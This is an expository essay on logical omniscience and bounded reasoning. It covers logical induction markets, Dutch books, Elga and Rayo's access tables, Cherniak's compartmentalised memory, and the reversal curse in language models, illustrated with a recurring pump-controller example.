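Hacking also denies that people automatically know the consequences of what they know. Someone can know A, know "if A then B", and still not know B because they have not put the two together. So a controller that is certain of all three premises of CHAIN may give "valve V must be opened" a probability of 0.5 until it combines them. Decision theory grouped this controller with one whose log entries conflict. Hacking's rule separates them because only the controller with conflicting entries violates a logical relation it could be expected to know.

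The rule requires too little before the agent has done any work. An agent that knows that the digit is exactly one of 0 to 9 must give the ten possibilities probabilities that add up to 1. But it may give 0.91 to 9 and 0.01 to each of the others, without any reason for preferring 9. Garrabrant and colleagues make this complaint about all proposals that suspend the law until someone proves the implication, because such proposals don't specify which probabilities the agent should have in the meantime.

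I. J. Good had worried about the same conflict since 1950. He later used the name "dynamic probability" for a probability that changes through thought, without new evidence. The 500-digit number in Lipman's example is a good illustration. About one in 1,150 numbers of that length is prime, so an agent that knows only the length might start there. It then checks for small factors, and each one it rules out raises the probability:

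| The number is not divisible by | Chance that it is prime |
|---|---|
| (nothing checked) | 1 in 1,150 |
| 2 | 1 in 575 |
| 2 or 3 | 1 in 383 |
| 2, 3 or 5 | 1 in 307 |
| 2, 3, 5 or 7 | 1 in 263 |

If the agent then finds that 11 divides the number, the probability drops to 0, even though the agent has examined only the number it started with.

Protos also used estimates of this kind when it treated the result of its unfinished calculation as uncertain. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) explains that such estimates can't be expected to obey the laws of probability because obeying them takes computation. Good proposed a weaker form of coherence for limited reasoners, but dynamic probability by itself is mostly a description. It allows the chance that a number is prime to rise from 1 in 575 to 1 in 383, but it gives no general rule for how far a thought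 should change a belief.

Such a rule would also help with a puzzle about scientific evidence. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit did not fit Newton's theory when Einstein found that general relativity explained it, and physicists took this as strong support for the new theory. But in the standard account, a coherent agent uses all its evidence from the start and already knows what every theory implies. If it gives an observation probability 1, that observation cannot raise the probability of anything. The support came from discovering that the theory implied the observation, and only a reasoner that isn't logically omniscient can discover this.

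In 2004 the logician Haim Gaifman proposed to make coherence relative to a limited set of sentences. The agent's probabilities have to respect only the logical relations it can prove using sentences in the set. For the digit of π, the set might contain the ten possibilities and the statement that exactly one of them is true. A probability of 0.1 for each is then coherent, because the calculation that would determine the digit requires a vast number of intermediate results that are not in the set.

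In CHAIN, by contrast, a set that contains the three premises and their parts also contains every line of the proof, so an agent that is certain of the premises has to be certain that the valve must be opened. It may keep the probability of that conclusion at 0.5 only if the set omits "tank T is not cooled" or one of the rules. Gaifman's account therefore suits conclusions with long proofs better than conclusions with short proofs that the agent has overlooked. Somebody also has to choose the set, as with Savage's small worlds and the awareness sets of Fagin and Halpern.

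### A market in sentences

Neither Hacking nor Gaifman explains why 0.1 is a better estimate than 0.91 for a digit nobody has computed. Logical induction, which Garrabrant and four colleagues developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains this by treating an agent's beliefs as market prices.

Each sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. On day n, the agent posts a price Pₙ(φ) for every sentence φ and will buy or sell shares at that price. If it posts 10 cents for SEVEN, its probability for SEVEN is 0.1. A program called the deductive process eventually outputs every theorem, one at a time, but it may take a very long time to reach a particular one.

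A trader is a program that looks at the prices each day and decides how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell. It must be efficient, which here means that the time it uses on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. If it buys s shares of φ at price p, its gain is

s × (W(φ) − p)

where W(φ) is 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false, and s is negative for a sale.

Many sentences stay undecided for a long time, some of them forever, so the definition has to value shares that have not paid out. It values them in every plausible world, which is any assignment of true and false to sentences that fits the theorems published so far and respects "and", "or" and "not". Until the deductive process settles the digit, a trader that bought one share of SEVEN for 10 cents is up 90 cents in some plausible worlds and down 10 cents in others.

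A trader exploits the market if its total gain, taken over all days and all worlds that are plausible on those days, has a lower limit but no upper limit. In other words, it risks a bounded amount and its profits can grow without bound. The logical induction criterion is that

no efficient trader exploits the market

and a logical inductor is any sequence of prices that satisfies it.

The condition about risk rules out reckless traders. A trader that buys a share of SEVEN for 10 cents every day could gain enormously if the digit is a 7. But it could also be down $100 after a thousand days and $100,000 after a million, so it does not count as exploiting the market.

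One consequence of the criterion is that the price of each sentence must converge. Suppose the price of some sentence kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents forever. A trader could buy one share whenever the price was low and sell it whenever the price was high. It would make at least 20 cents per cycle and never risk more than 40 cents, so its profit would have no limit. The price in a logical inductor can therefore swing this way only a finite number of times.

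### How the algorithm sets its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists by describing one. It has three parts.

The first gives every trader a series of budgets. The algorithm lists all the efficient traders and considers one more of them each day. For each trader k and each whole number b, it runs a copy of the trader and cuts it off before its possible losses exceed b dollars.

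The second part combines all these copies into one large trader. The copy of trader k with budget b has its trades scaled down by a factor of 2^(k+b). Adding up the scaled budgets shows that the large trader can never lose more than

Σ b × 2^(−k−b) = 2 dollars

with the sum running over all k and b from 1 upwards.

The third part sets prices that give the large trader almost no profit. One could raise the price of each sentence the large trader would buy and lower the price of each one it would sell, keeping every price between $0 and $1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some set of prices would stay the same under this adjustment. At those prices, the large trader buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, and neither trade can make a profit. The algorithm approximates these prices closely enough that the large trader gains at most 2^(−n) dollars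 on day n, and so at most $1 in total.

Suppose one trader believes SEVEN is worth 10 cents and buys 10 × (0.1 − p) shares at price p, so the trader sells when p is above 0.1. Another believes SEVEN is worth 30 cents and buys 5 × (0.3 − p) shares. The price settles at about 0.17, where their orders cancel. If the second trader loses its budget on similar bets, the price falls to 0.1.

By definition, a trader's orders must change gradually with the price, because Brouwer's theorem requires this. If a trader bought below 50 cents and sold at 50 cents or more, the adjustment would not stop at any price.

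We can now prove by contradiction that no trader can win. Suppose that trader k made unlimited profits while never risking more than b dollars. The algorithm would never cut off trader k's copy with budget b. A fixed fraction of an unlimited profit is still unlimited, and the other copies together can lose at most $2, so the large trader would make an unlimited profit, which is impossible because its profit never exceeds $1.

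### The price of a digit over time

The nth digit of π takes only polynomial time in n to compute, so a trader could work it out by day n and know what a share on that digit was worth. The π example therefore needs a digit much farther along, such as digit number 10ⁿ on day n. No known method can settle whether that digit is a 7 in the time a trader has.

Early prices for these sentences can be almost anything. Suppose they stay at 30 cents. A trader that starts with $1 can sell half a share for every dollar it has, wait for the deductive process to settle the digit, and repeat. Its money grows by 15 per cent when the digit is not a 7 and shrinks by 35 per cent when it is. After 100 digits, ten of them 7s, it has

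1.15⁹⁰ × 0.65¹⁰ ≈ 3,900 dollars

and it never risked more than its original dollar. If the price stayed at 30 cents forever, the profit would have no limit, which the criterion forbids. At 5 cents, a trader that buys would profit in the same way. At 10 cents neither strategy works, so if no efficient trader can find a better pattern in these digits than their overall frequency, the price on day n of the sentence about digit 10ⁿ approaches 10 cents as n grows.

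Once the market has learned this frequency, the price of a newly considered remote digit starts near 10 cents and stays there while nobody can compute the digit. During that time, the agent's estimate is incoherent but good. When the deductive process publishes the answer, traders can buy shares certain to pay $1 or sell shares certain to pay nothing, and the price moves toward the correct value.

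Prices must also respect logical relations that have not yet been proved. If the ten sentences about a remote digit cost 12 cents each, a trader could sell one share of each for a total of $1.20 and later pay out only $1, because exactly one sentence must be true. The trader doesn't need to know which one. So the ten prices must come to add up to $1 long before anyone computes the digit. In a similar example from Garrabrant and colleagues, a program's outputs always fall in a fixed range. The market learns to price "the output on input n is in the range" near $1 by day n, even if running the program on that input would take far longer.

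In the limit, the prices are coherent. The price of every theorem approaches $1, the price of every contradiction approaches $0, and no sentence has a higher limiting price than a sentence it implies. Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that earlier writers had wanted in such a reasoner. They designed their algorithm to have two of them, computability and resistance to efficient exploitation, and proved that ten more follow.

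One of those ten is knowledge of its own beliefs. The market prices sentences about its own prices, such as "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". If the price were clearly below 50 cents, the sentence would be true and worth $1, and if it were clearly above, the sentence would be false and worth nothing. The price of such sentences approaches 50 cents, and traders cannot profit from its tiny movements around that figure because their orders must change gradually. Unlike Lakemeyer and Levesque's agents, a logical inductor has beliefs about what more reasoning would bring, and it comes to trust its future prices more than its present ones.

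### No deadline

None of these results guarantees a good price on any particular day. The criterion rules out only unlimited profit, so changing the prices on any finite number of days does not violate it.

CHAIN shows how weak this is for a pump controller. Suppose the deductive process publishes the three premises on day 1. "Valve V must be opened" is then true in every plausible world, and a trader that buys one share a day at 50 cents makes a certain 50 cents each time. The price must therefore approach $1 eventually. But with the weights described above, the trader numbered 20 in the list, with a budget of $1, could make as much as

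3 × 2²¹ ≈ 6.3 million dollars

before its profits contradicted the $1 limit on the large trader. At 50 cents a day, that takes about 34,000 years. The actual algorithm might correct the price much sooner, but this argument doesn't show that it will. CASES gives the same result, because "maintenance should be called" is also true in every plausible world. The criterion makes no distinction between an argument that needs cases and one that doesn't.

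Small errors last longer than large ones. In the market for digits, a trader that always bets the best fraction of its money doubles it about every 6 bets when the price is 30 cents, but only about every 1,320 bets when the price is 11 cents. Bets on remote digits can also take a long time to settle. If the deductive process reaches digit 10ⁿ on day 10ⁿ, it will have settled only six of these daily sentences after a million days. The market can also learn from other digits, but the theorem gives no useful limit on how long that takes.

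The algorithm is also slow. It finds its prices by trying combinations until one works. Pricing only 20 sentences in one-cent steps would give 101²⁰, or about 10⁴⁰, combinations. Adding one more sentence would give more than Cherniak's imaginary computer could check in the history of the universe. A cleverer search might help, but Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "ultimately impractical". They also acknowledge that it has no way to concentrate on the sentences that matter for a decision, which was the allowance Savage had asked for.

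Some of the other missing properties are impossible for any algorithm. Ideally, for example, an agent that saw more and more cases of a true rule about all numbers would become certain of the rule in the limit, but no computable method can guarantee this while its beliefs also become fully coherent. Research on such limits continues, as in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026), which concerns computable inductive logics. For an engineer, though, the more serious gap, which *ARCHES* identifies, is that the theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task.

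### From prices to choices

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies a similar idea directly to decisions. Its agent faces an endless series of choices and receives a reward after each one. The theory replaces traders with hypotheses, which are efficient programs that output a recommended option and a promised reward for each decision.

Roughly, the agent must meet two conditions. Its estimates of its rewards must not be too high on average in the long run. And if a hypothesis keeps predicting higher rewards than the agent expects, the agent must have repeatedly followed its recommendations and found that the rewards fell short of the predictions. An agent that meets both conditions can't keep ignoring good advice, because it would have to show that the advice had failed.

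Suppose that in each decision the agent can take 8 cents in cash or a ticket that pays $1 if some remote digit of π is a 7. One hypothesis recommends the ticket and promises 50 cents. When the agent tests it, the average reward is 10 cents, so the agent may reject it. Another recommends the ticket and promises 10 cents. It keeps its promise, and the agent has to do at least as well on average. If the digits are close enough for an efficient program to compute, a third hypothesis can recommend the ticket when the digit is a 7 and the cash when it isn't, for an average of

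0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 8 = 17.2 cents

and the agent must eventually match that too. It gets there without ever assigning a probability to a sentence about π.

The agent can find out which hypotheses are reliable by holding an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it predicts, and the highest bidder makes the decision, pays its bid and keeps the reward. Hypotheses that predict too much reward run out of money, but small regular allowances let them bid again and be retested. These tests need not lose the agent much reward. If it tested a bad hypothesis on decisions 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, it would run only a thousand tests in its first million decisions.

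This works if the agent can survive its tests. A pump controller would have to repeatedly test a hypothesis that predicted a high reward for leaving the valve shut while the tank overheated. The loss from each test becomes negligible when averaged over an endless series of decisions, but the series ends if the first test destroys the tank.

Oesterheld and colleagues also considered a problem that more computing power would not solve. Logical omniscience leads to contradictions when the agent's surroundings contain a description of the agent. Suppose that option A pays 40 cents, while option B pays $1 if the agent is going to take A and nothing if it is going to take B. An agent that knew it would take A would know that B would pay $1, so it should take B. But if it knew it would take B, it would know that B would pay nothing, so it should take A. An agent that learns from tests avoids this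 contradiction. Every time it takes B it gets nothing, so it rejects the hypotheses that B will pay $1 and settles on A.

Games have this structure because each player tries to predict the others. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem for their agents. Folk theorems in game theory show that repeated play can settle on a wide range of outcomes, typically any that gives each player more than it could secure alone. Two such agents may therefore learn to cooperate, but the theory does not guarantee it.

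*Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a related use for logical induction itself. Some programs for playing such games cooperate only if they can prove, within a set budget, that the opponent will cooperate. If the shortest proof is one step over the budget, the program acts as if no proof existed. A player with a logical inductor could instead assign a probability to "the opponent cooperates" and revise it while still searching for a proof.

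### Can a slow reasoner be blamed for a sure loss?

All this rests on the idea that an agent with bad beliefs will lose money. In the Dutch book about rain, anyone, including the agent, could see the loss by adding two prices. In the π case, only someone who has computed the digit can see the loss. If the digit is a 7, a bookmaker who has computed it can buy a ticket on SEVEN for 10 cents and be certain to make 90 cents. The philosopher Ellery Eells, whose 1990 discussion Garrabrant and colleagues cite, noticed that under the usual definition, a Dutch book requires only that the bookmaker know some logical fact that the agent doesn't.

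That alone seems a poor reason to call the agent irrational. A bookmaker who has already seen a coin land heads can also buy a ticket on heads for 50 cents and be certain of a profit, and nobody thinks the seller should have given heads a probability of 1. A defender of coherence could rightly reply that the agent could have worked out the digit by thinking, but not how the coin landed. But working out the digit costs something. If it costs $2, an agent that computes the digit before selling one ticket ends up at least $1.10 worse off than one that sells the ticket and loses.

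The argument also assumes that an agent should be willing to buy or sell at its own probability, and this is unwise against someone who may have computed more. Suppose one customer in ten knows the digit and buys only if it is a 7, while the others buy regardless. At a price s, the seller's average profit per customer is

0.9 × (s − 0.1) + 0.1 × 0.1 × (s − 1)

which is zero when s is about 11 cents. The seller can believe that the probability is exactly 0.1 and still have good reason to refuse 10 cents.

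Repeated losses are harder to excuse. If the same customer keeps buying tickets on SEVEN, the possible loss soon exceeds the $2 that the calculation would cost, and the customer's eagerness is evidence about the digit. Logical induction uses such evidence, because the algorithm takes the traders' orders into account when it sets its prices. An agent that loses forever has had every opportunity to learn, which is the best argument for a criterion that allows any limited loss and rules out only unlimited ones.

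But the criterion protects an agent only from traders that are slower than it is. Each day the algorithm runs a growing list of traders and then does much more computation to set its prices. Polynomial time is also a generous limit, since a trader that needed n¹⁰⁰ steps on day n would still count as efficient. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (MacFie, 2017) also considers traders with limited computing resources, in a model of fair bets on unproven mathematical statements. Anyone who builds such a model has to decide whether the agent's or the bookmaker's limits matter.

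For the pump controller, the agent's limits are the ones that matter. A controller that gives "valve V must be opened" a probability of 0.5 before it has combined the premises of CHAIN doesn't break any of Hacking's rules, and it can satisfy the logical induction criterion as long as it eventually corrects the probability. But if it has a spare second and the tank is at risk, it is a mistake not to make the two short inferences. On the figures used for CHAIN in the previous section, they would use up 0.2 and save 1 on average. The seller of SEVEN doesn't make this mistake by declining to spend $2 to avoid losing 90 cents, although both the seller and the controller would be certain to lose to someone who had finished the calculation.

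## Beliefs available for one task and not for another

An agent can have the answer to a question in memory and still fail to give it. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, illustrate this with the puzzle "Is there a word of English ending in the letters 'MT'?"

Many people who are asked for an English word ending in "mt" need a while to think of "dreamt", although they could spell it all along. If someone had told them beforehand that "dreamt" ends in "mt", they might have said they already knew. The philosophers Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo modelled this puzzle on one with the answer "deny", which Lawrence Powers published in 1978. They suggest that solving the "mt" puzzle makes old information available for a new purpose.

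### Belief as a capacity to act

This suggestion develops an idea of Robert Stalnaker's. In *Inquiry* (1984), he treats belief as a capacity to act. Roughly, people believe something if they are disposed to act in ways that would satisfy their desires if it were true. He represents a state of belief as a set of possible worlds, as Hintikka did, so he has to explain why people do not seem logically omniscient.

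Part of his explanation concerns language. On this view, nobody can fail to believe a necessary truth, because it holds in every possible world, but people can fail to realise that a particular sentence expresses it. In *Logical omniscience*, Schwarz gives an everyday example of ignorance about words. Someone outdoors in a T-shirt may know that it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius and still say, "I don't know if it's warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit." The two temperatures are the same, and the speaker is unsure only about the Fahrenheit scale.

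The other part is fragmentation. A person can have several belief states at once, each guiding different actions. If one state includes P and another includes Q, the person believes both but may have no state that includes "P and Q". A pump controller could be divided in this way. One state, which guides its work on the pump, might include OFF and "if OFF then UNCOOLED", and therefore UNCOOLED. If only the other state, which guides its work on the valve, includes "if UNCOOLED then OPEN", neither state includes OPEN. In CASES, one state might include "S1 or S2" and another the two rules about calling maintenance.

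For a machine that only answers questions, a designer could set a time limit and count as available whatever the machine would answer within it. In 1991 Stalnaker doubted that this would work for belief in general. The same fact answers both "What are the prime factors of 1591?" and "Are 37 and 43 the prime factors of 1591?" One multiplication is enough to answer the second question, but someone who tries the primes in order needs twelve divisions to find 37. If a person can produce the fact in time for only one of the questions, we cannot say whether it is available without naming the question. People also use their beliefs for much besides answering questions.

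### Access tables

Elga and Rayo therefore include the task in the description of the agent. Their access table lists the conditions in which an agent might have to act and the information immediately available in each. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, turn the puzzle into a crossword clue with four blanks followed by M and T. The table for a solver who gets stuck might be:

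| Task | Available information |
|---|---|
| Use "dreamt" in an essay | "dreamt" is an English word spelled D-R-E-A-M-T |
| Say whether "dreamt" ends in "mt" | the same |
| Fill in the four blanks before M and T | nothing that helps |

A solver who immediately fills in the blanks has the spelling in all three rows. Both solvers know the word, so a plain list of their beliefs would not show why only one succeeds.

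Databases have the same problem. Elga and Rayo recall that computer hackers in the early 1980s prized "reverse phone books", which were sorted by number. A hacker who had only a number could look up the name, call, and use the name to gain the person's confidence. An ordinary phone book contained exactly the same listings but was almost useless for this. For an electronic directory indexed only by name, the table is:

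| Task | Available within one second |
|---|---|
| Given a name, find the number | the number |
| Given a number, find the name | nothing, usually |

Suppose the directory has a million listings and the program can check a thousand of them a second. Because the names are in order, each check can rule out half of the remaining listings, so finding a name takes about 20 checks, or 0.02 seconds. To find a number, the program has to read through the listings until it comes to the right one, which takes more than eight minutes on average. With an hour to search, it would have the answer for both tasks, so the table depends on the deadline. (Language models can show a similar one-way access, known as the reversal curse.)

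A second index, sorted by number, would solve the problem, but it would use more memory and the program would have to make every change twice. If Ann's number changes and the program updates only the index sorted by name, a search for Ann gives her new number, but a search for her old number still gives her name.

Tasks can also be physical. Elga and Rayo describe a patient with brain damage who could not report the angle of a slot or turn a card to match it, but could easily post the card through the slot. Healthy people can also have conflicting information for different tasks. Cyclists typically start a right turn by steering left, but most say the opposite when they explain how to turn.

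Information can be available without being stored. Elga and Rayo borrow an analogy from the logician Rohit Parikh, who points out that a customer may care only that a book ships quickly, not whether the seller stocks it or prints it on demand. Similarly, a controller that looks up OPEN and one that derives it in a millisecond have the same access table. An empty row in the table also doesn't show whether the program has yet to derive the answer or has stored it and can't find it.

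### Choosing from one row at a time

To turn these tables into a decision theory, Elga and Rayo give each row its own probabilities. If P_c is the probability function for condition c, their rule is:

in condition c, take the action with the highest expected utility according to P_c

Suppose someone offers to sell the stuck solver a $4 ticket that pays $10 if a common English word ends in "mt". The row for the crossword gives this a probability of 0.2, so the ticket is worth $2 to the solver, who declines. If the seller had mentioned "dreamt" first, a different row would have applied, with a probability of 0.99. The ticket would then have been worth $9.90, and the solver would have bought it. An agent with the same probabilities in every row follows ordinary decision theory.

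The probabilities within a row have to be coherent, but different rows may contradict each other, which can be dangerous. Suppose the night and day shifts' logs again conflict about pump 3. The routine that sets the valve reads only the day log and gives OFF a probability of 0.05, while the routine that advises electricians reads only the night log and gives OFF 0.95.

Given the losses assumed earlier, the valve routine leaves the valve shut, and the other routine tells an electrician that the pump is off. Each choice follows the rule, but one must be a mistake, because the tank overheats if the pump is off and the electrician may be hurt if it is running. A controller that read both logs and gave OFF a probability of 0.5 would open the valve and warn the electrician.

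The controller is also open to a Dutch book, although each row is coherent. A bookmaker could buy a $1 ticket on OFF from the valve routine for 5 cents and sell the same ticket to the other routine for 95 cents. The controller would lose 90 cents whatever the state of the pump. The rule for choosing actions allows this because it applies to one row at a time. Elga and Rayo think rationality often requires an agent to make its state of mind more unified, but only when the effort is worthwhile.

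### Why memory has compartments

Christopher Cherniak (1983), in *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory*, explains why a sensible agent might have a divided memory. He starts from a standard psychological model with two kinds of memory. Short-term memory holds about six items, such as randomly chosen words, for less than half a minute unless the person repeats them. Long-term memory has no practical limit, but its contents are almost inert. A person can draw conclusions from beliefs, or notice that they conflict, only when those beliefs are in short-term memory together.

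Searching the whole of long-term memory for the right beliefs would take too long, so people search an organised part of it. Cherniak uses this to explain why many microbiologists failed to discover penicillin before Alexander Fleming. At least ten years before Fleming's discovery, they knew that moulds cause clear spots in bacterial cultures and that a clear spot means no bacteria are growing there. But they did not consider that moulds might release a substance that stops bacteria. Cherniak suggests that they had filed the fact about moulds under laboratory contamination and the fact about clear spots under microbiological theory.

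In his other example, Smith knows that a flame can ignite gasoline and that the match in his hand has a flame. He wants to see whether a gasoline tank is empty, so he holds the match near the opening and looks in. Because Smith needs light, he searches what he knows about lighting and misses the fact about gasoline, which is stored with what he knows about starting fires.

Compartments also let contradictions survive. A person with 1,000 beliefs would have to compare 499,500 pairs to find every pair that conflicts. If the beliefs are divided into 20 files of 50, comparing only those in the same file takes 24,500 comparisons, about 5 per cent as many. If each file groups related beliefs, this finds many of the conflicts but misses any between files. Even comparing every pair would miss contradictions that appear only among three or more beliefs, and checking all combinations is infeasible,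 as Cherniak's estimate for 138 propositions showed.

In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), Cherniak concludes that such a memory is worth having overall despite these drawbacks. An act like Smith's may look irrational on its own and still be a side effect of a memory that usually finds things quickly. This defends the filing system, but it doesn't justify every failure to check another file, especially before an act that could be fatal, when an extra search takes little effort compared with the risk.

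Cherniak also thinks that people with many beliefs should expect some to be false. If each of 1,000 independent beliefs has a 99 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is about 1 in 23,000. But adding the belief "at least one of my beliefs is false" makes the whole set inconsistent. Philosophers call this the preface paradox. Cherniak replies that adding this belief would be absurd for someone with a single belief, but does little harm for someone with so many beliefs that they probably conflict already.

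### Does a table explain anything?

An access table can look like a record of someone's behavior presented as a theory. For example, the theorist leaves the crossword row empty because the solver failed the crossword. The philosopher Aaron Norby, among others, has objected that if a table's conditions are too specific, it merely lists the agent's dispositions.

Elga and Rayo reply that a useful table reveals a pattern. They want the conditions narrow enough to capture as much of the agent's rational behaviour as possible, but broad enough to describe that behaviour systematically. The directory's table does both well, because its two rows predict the results of two million searches, one by name and one by number for each listing. A table with a separate row for every search would predict only what its author had already put in.

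Word recall is harder to divide into conditions. "Find a word from its last letters" is too broad, because people who struggle to name a word ending in "mt" can easily name words ending in "ing". The theorist could add a row to the table for rare endings, but might then need more rows for rare endings that rhyme with something familiar. Each added row improves the fit but makes the table more like a list of individual cases.

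Tables can still describe some states of mind that ordinary reports of belief cannot. Elga and Rayo imagine a witness who confidently picks men with thin, bearded faces out of line-ups, but confidently helps a police artist draw a fat face with no beard. She never hesitates, so it would be wrong to call her unsure about the beard. Calling her confused is correct, but doesn't distinguish her from a witness who picks beardless men and describes a beard to the artist. A table with one row for line-ups and another for sketches predicts what each witness will do.

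Elga and Rayo would say that someone has a belief if the whole table predicts enough of the behaviour typical of people who have it. How much is enough depends on the case, and they don't expect a simple rule. The witness need not believe what any one row contains. If a single row were enough, the stuck solver would be confident both that "dreamt" is an English word with that spelling and that it isn't, since the crossword row gives the spelling a low probability.

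A table also does not explain what causes the pattern. Elga and Rayo leave out the cause deliberately, because they want to describe the information of agents whose minds work in very different ways. The directory fails because of its index, and Cherniak explains Smith's mistake in a similar way. But Cherniak infers how Smith filed his beliefs from the same mistake that the filing is supposed to explain. Testing such an explanation would require evidence from other tasks about how the beliefs are filed. By contrast, an engineer can inspect a database's index before anyone uses the database and predict which searches will fail.

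### Is each row still omniscient?

Dividing an agent's beliefs among rows may only replace one logically omniscient agent with several. Each row's probabilities are coherent, so every necessary truth has probability 1 in each row. Elga and Rayo accept this for propositions, which they treat as sets of possible worlds, but not for sentences. In some possible worlds, people use "and" and "or" with different meanings. An agent that hasn't ruled out those worlds can be unsure whether a complicated sentence is true, even if it is a logical truth in English as we use it.

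They still want a competent agent to recognise obvious implications. For example, nobody who understands "and" should find "it is sunny and windy" more probable than "it is sunny". This requirement causes trouble for an agent with only one set of probabilities. If each sentence in a series obviously implies the next, then

P(A₁) ≤ P(A₂) ≤ … ≤ P(Aₙ)

so an agent that respects every obvious step must also respect the step from A₁ to Aₙ, which may be far from obvious. With several rows, the agent can recognise each step when it attends to the sentences involved, while no row contains all the steps.

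Elga and Rayo apply this to the logician Gottlob Frege, who believed that every concept has an extension, the collection of things that fall under it. In 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him that his system contained a contradiction. Frege understood his principles and could recognise their obvious consequences when he considered them, but he had not considered the one Russell pointed out.

To model the reasoning itself, they imagine that Professor Moriarty offers Dr Watson a bet. For £5, Watson can buy a ticket that pays £100 if this sentence is true, where S means "it is sunny" and W means "it is windy":

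((S and not-W) or S) and not-(W and S) and ((S and W) or W)

Suppose Watson at first gives the sentence a probability of 0.1. The ticket then seems worth £10, so he would buy it, expecting a profit of £5. But he can also examine the sentence one part at a time. The first part is true exactly when S is, the last is true exactly when W is, and the middle part rules out both being true. As he considers each part, he updates every row of his table, until the probability of the whole sentence falls to 0 and he refuses the bet.

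The same rule that governs the bet also governs the decision to think about it. If Watson worked out the answer first, he would buy only if the sentence were true, so he expects

0.1 × £95 = £9.50

Thinking is therefore worth up to £4.50 to Watson, before subtracting its cost. This amount is the value of computation, and calculating it can lead to the regress that Lipman studied. Elga and Rayo use the rule to judge Watson's choices from outside and do not require him to do the calculation.

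Elga and Rayo's model is deliberately simple, and some of its requirements are still too strict. The philosopher Sinan Dogramaci gave them an example. Suppose a poker player is thinking about "the card is an ace" and "the card is a heart" for a card from a shuffled deck, and correctly gives them probabilities of 4/52 and 13/52, with 1/52 for both being true. The model requires the player to immediately give "the card is an ace or a heart" a probability of 16/52, but most people would need a moment to work that out. The model also assumes perfect memory, so Watson can never forget a step. Elga and Rayo make this assumption for simplicity, but it rules out the failures of recall that their tables were meant to describe.

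Chess is a harder case, because a player can make a mistake without being uncertain about any words. Schwarz describes making a move that lets his opponent force checkmate in two moves. He knew where the pieces were and how they could move. If the row that guided his choice contained all this, it also contained the fact that the move would lose, because the move loses in every possible world with the same position and rules. To represent his mistake, the table would have to leave out some of the information he was using to choose his move.

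Schwarz thinks fragmentation is on the right track, because his problem was "one of access, not ignorance", but too crude. People can often combine two or three relevant facts but not seven or eight. With eight facts, a theorist could add a row for each of the 28 pairs and 56 triples, but these rows would not explain why the person stops at three. Levels of belief, like those of Liu and colleagues, suit this failure better because they measure how much work it takes to combine facts. But they do not describe the solver who can't find "dreamt", since an agent in that logic can access everything it has stored at every level.

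A related theory makes belief relative to a question instead of a task. Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal, in *The Role of Questions, Circumstances, and Algorithms in Belief*, argue that this avoids some of the problems of logical omniscience but runs into closely related ones. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes fragmentation from theories that explain limited access by how an agent processes its representations. Schwarz's own description is closer to the processing theories. An agent stores information in many formats and has to retrieve it in the format that a task requires. Retrieval can fail because the conversion is too hard or the index is poor. He is not sure that any theory can describe such failures systematically without specifying how a particular agent's memory works.

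## Language models that store facts they cannot recall

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts so that the model gets better at predicting the next token of a text. If many training texts continue "The capital of France is" with "Paris", the adjustments raise the probability of "Paris" after those words and similar ones. Unlike a database, the model has no index or list of sentences that an engineer can search. Researchers call storing a fact in the parameters "encoding" and producing it when asked "recall".

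The model writes an answer one token at a time. If the answer *a* consists of the tokens a₁, a₂ and a₃, the probability that the model gives it in reply to the question *q* is

P(a | q) = P(a₁ | q) × P(a₂ | q, a₁) × P(a₃ | q, a₁, a₂)

Each factor depends on the text so far, so the form of the question can affect whether the model recalls a fact. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) mentions a common picture of the mechanism, in which some of a model's layers work like a table of keys and values. The key is a pattern in the preceding text, and the value is information about what should come next. If a question doesn't produce the right key, the model may fail to give a fact it has encoded.

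### The reversal curse

The best-known failure of this kind depends on word order. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained GPT-3 further on short statements about invented people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The model saw 30 paraphrases of each statement, all in the same order. They then asked about the people in both directions:

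| Order in training | Correct, same order | Correct, reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The effect also seemed to occur with facts about real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but when given the parent it named the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, but when given her name it could not name her son. Models could easily reverse a statement that appeared in the prompt, so the problem came from what they had learned in training, not from an inability to make the inference.

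The 2023 experiment suggests that the reverse fact is missing, rather than stored but hard to recall. When Berglund and colleagues gave the model a description, the correct name was no more probable than a random name from the training set. Even a weak memory should have raised its probability a little. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) derives the same result for a simplified model. Training that model only from names to descriptions fills in the weights for that direction but leaves the weights from descriptions to names at zero.

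Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, argued instead that the models have poor backward recall. They trained six open models on the same kind of statement and added multiple-choice questions with four options, so guessing would score 25 per cent. After training with the name first, the models scored at most 4 out of 100 when they had to produce a name from a description, but they picked the right name in 65 to 78 per cent of the multiple-choice questions.

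After training with the description first, the results were the other way round. The models scored 85 to 94 per cent when producing the name, but only 22 to 31 per cent when picking it from a list. Lin and colleagues attribute this to a tendency to start from the names in a question and recall the facts stored about each. Similarly, someone with a phone number, four possible names and a directory sorted by name can find whose number it is by looking up each name. So success on multiple choice does not show that the model has stored the reverse fact.

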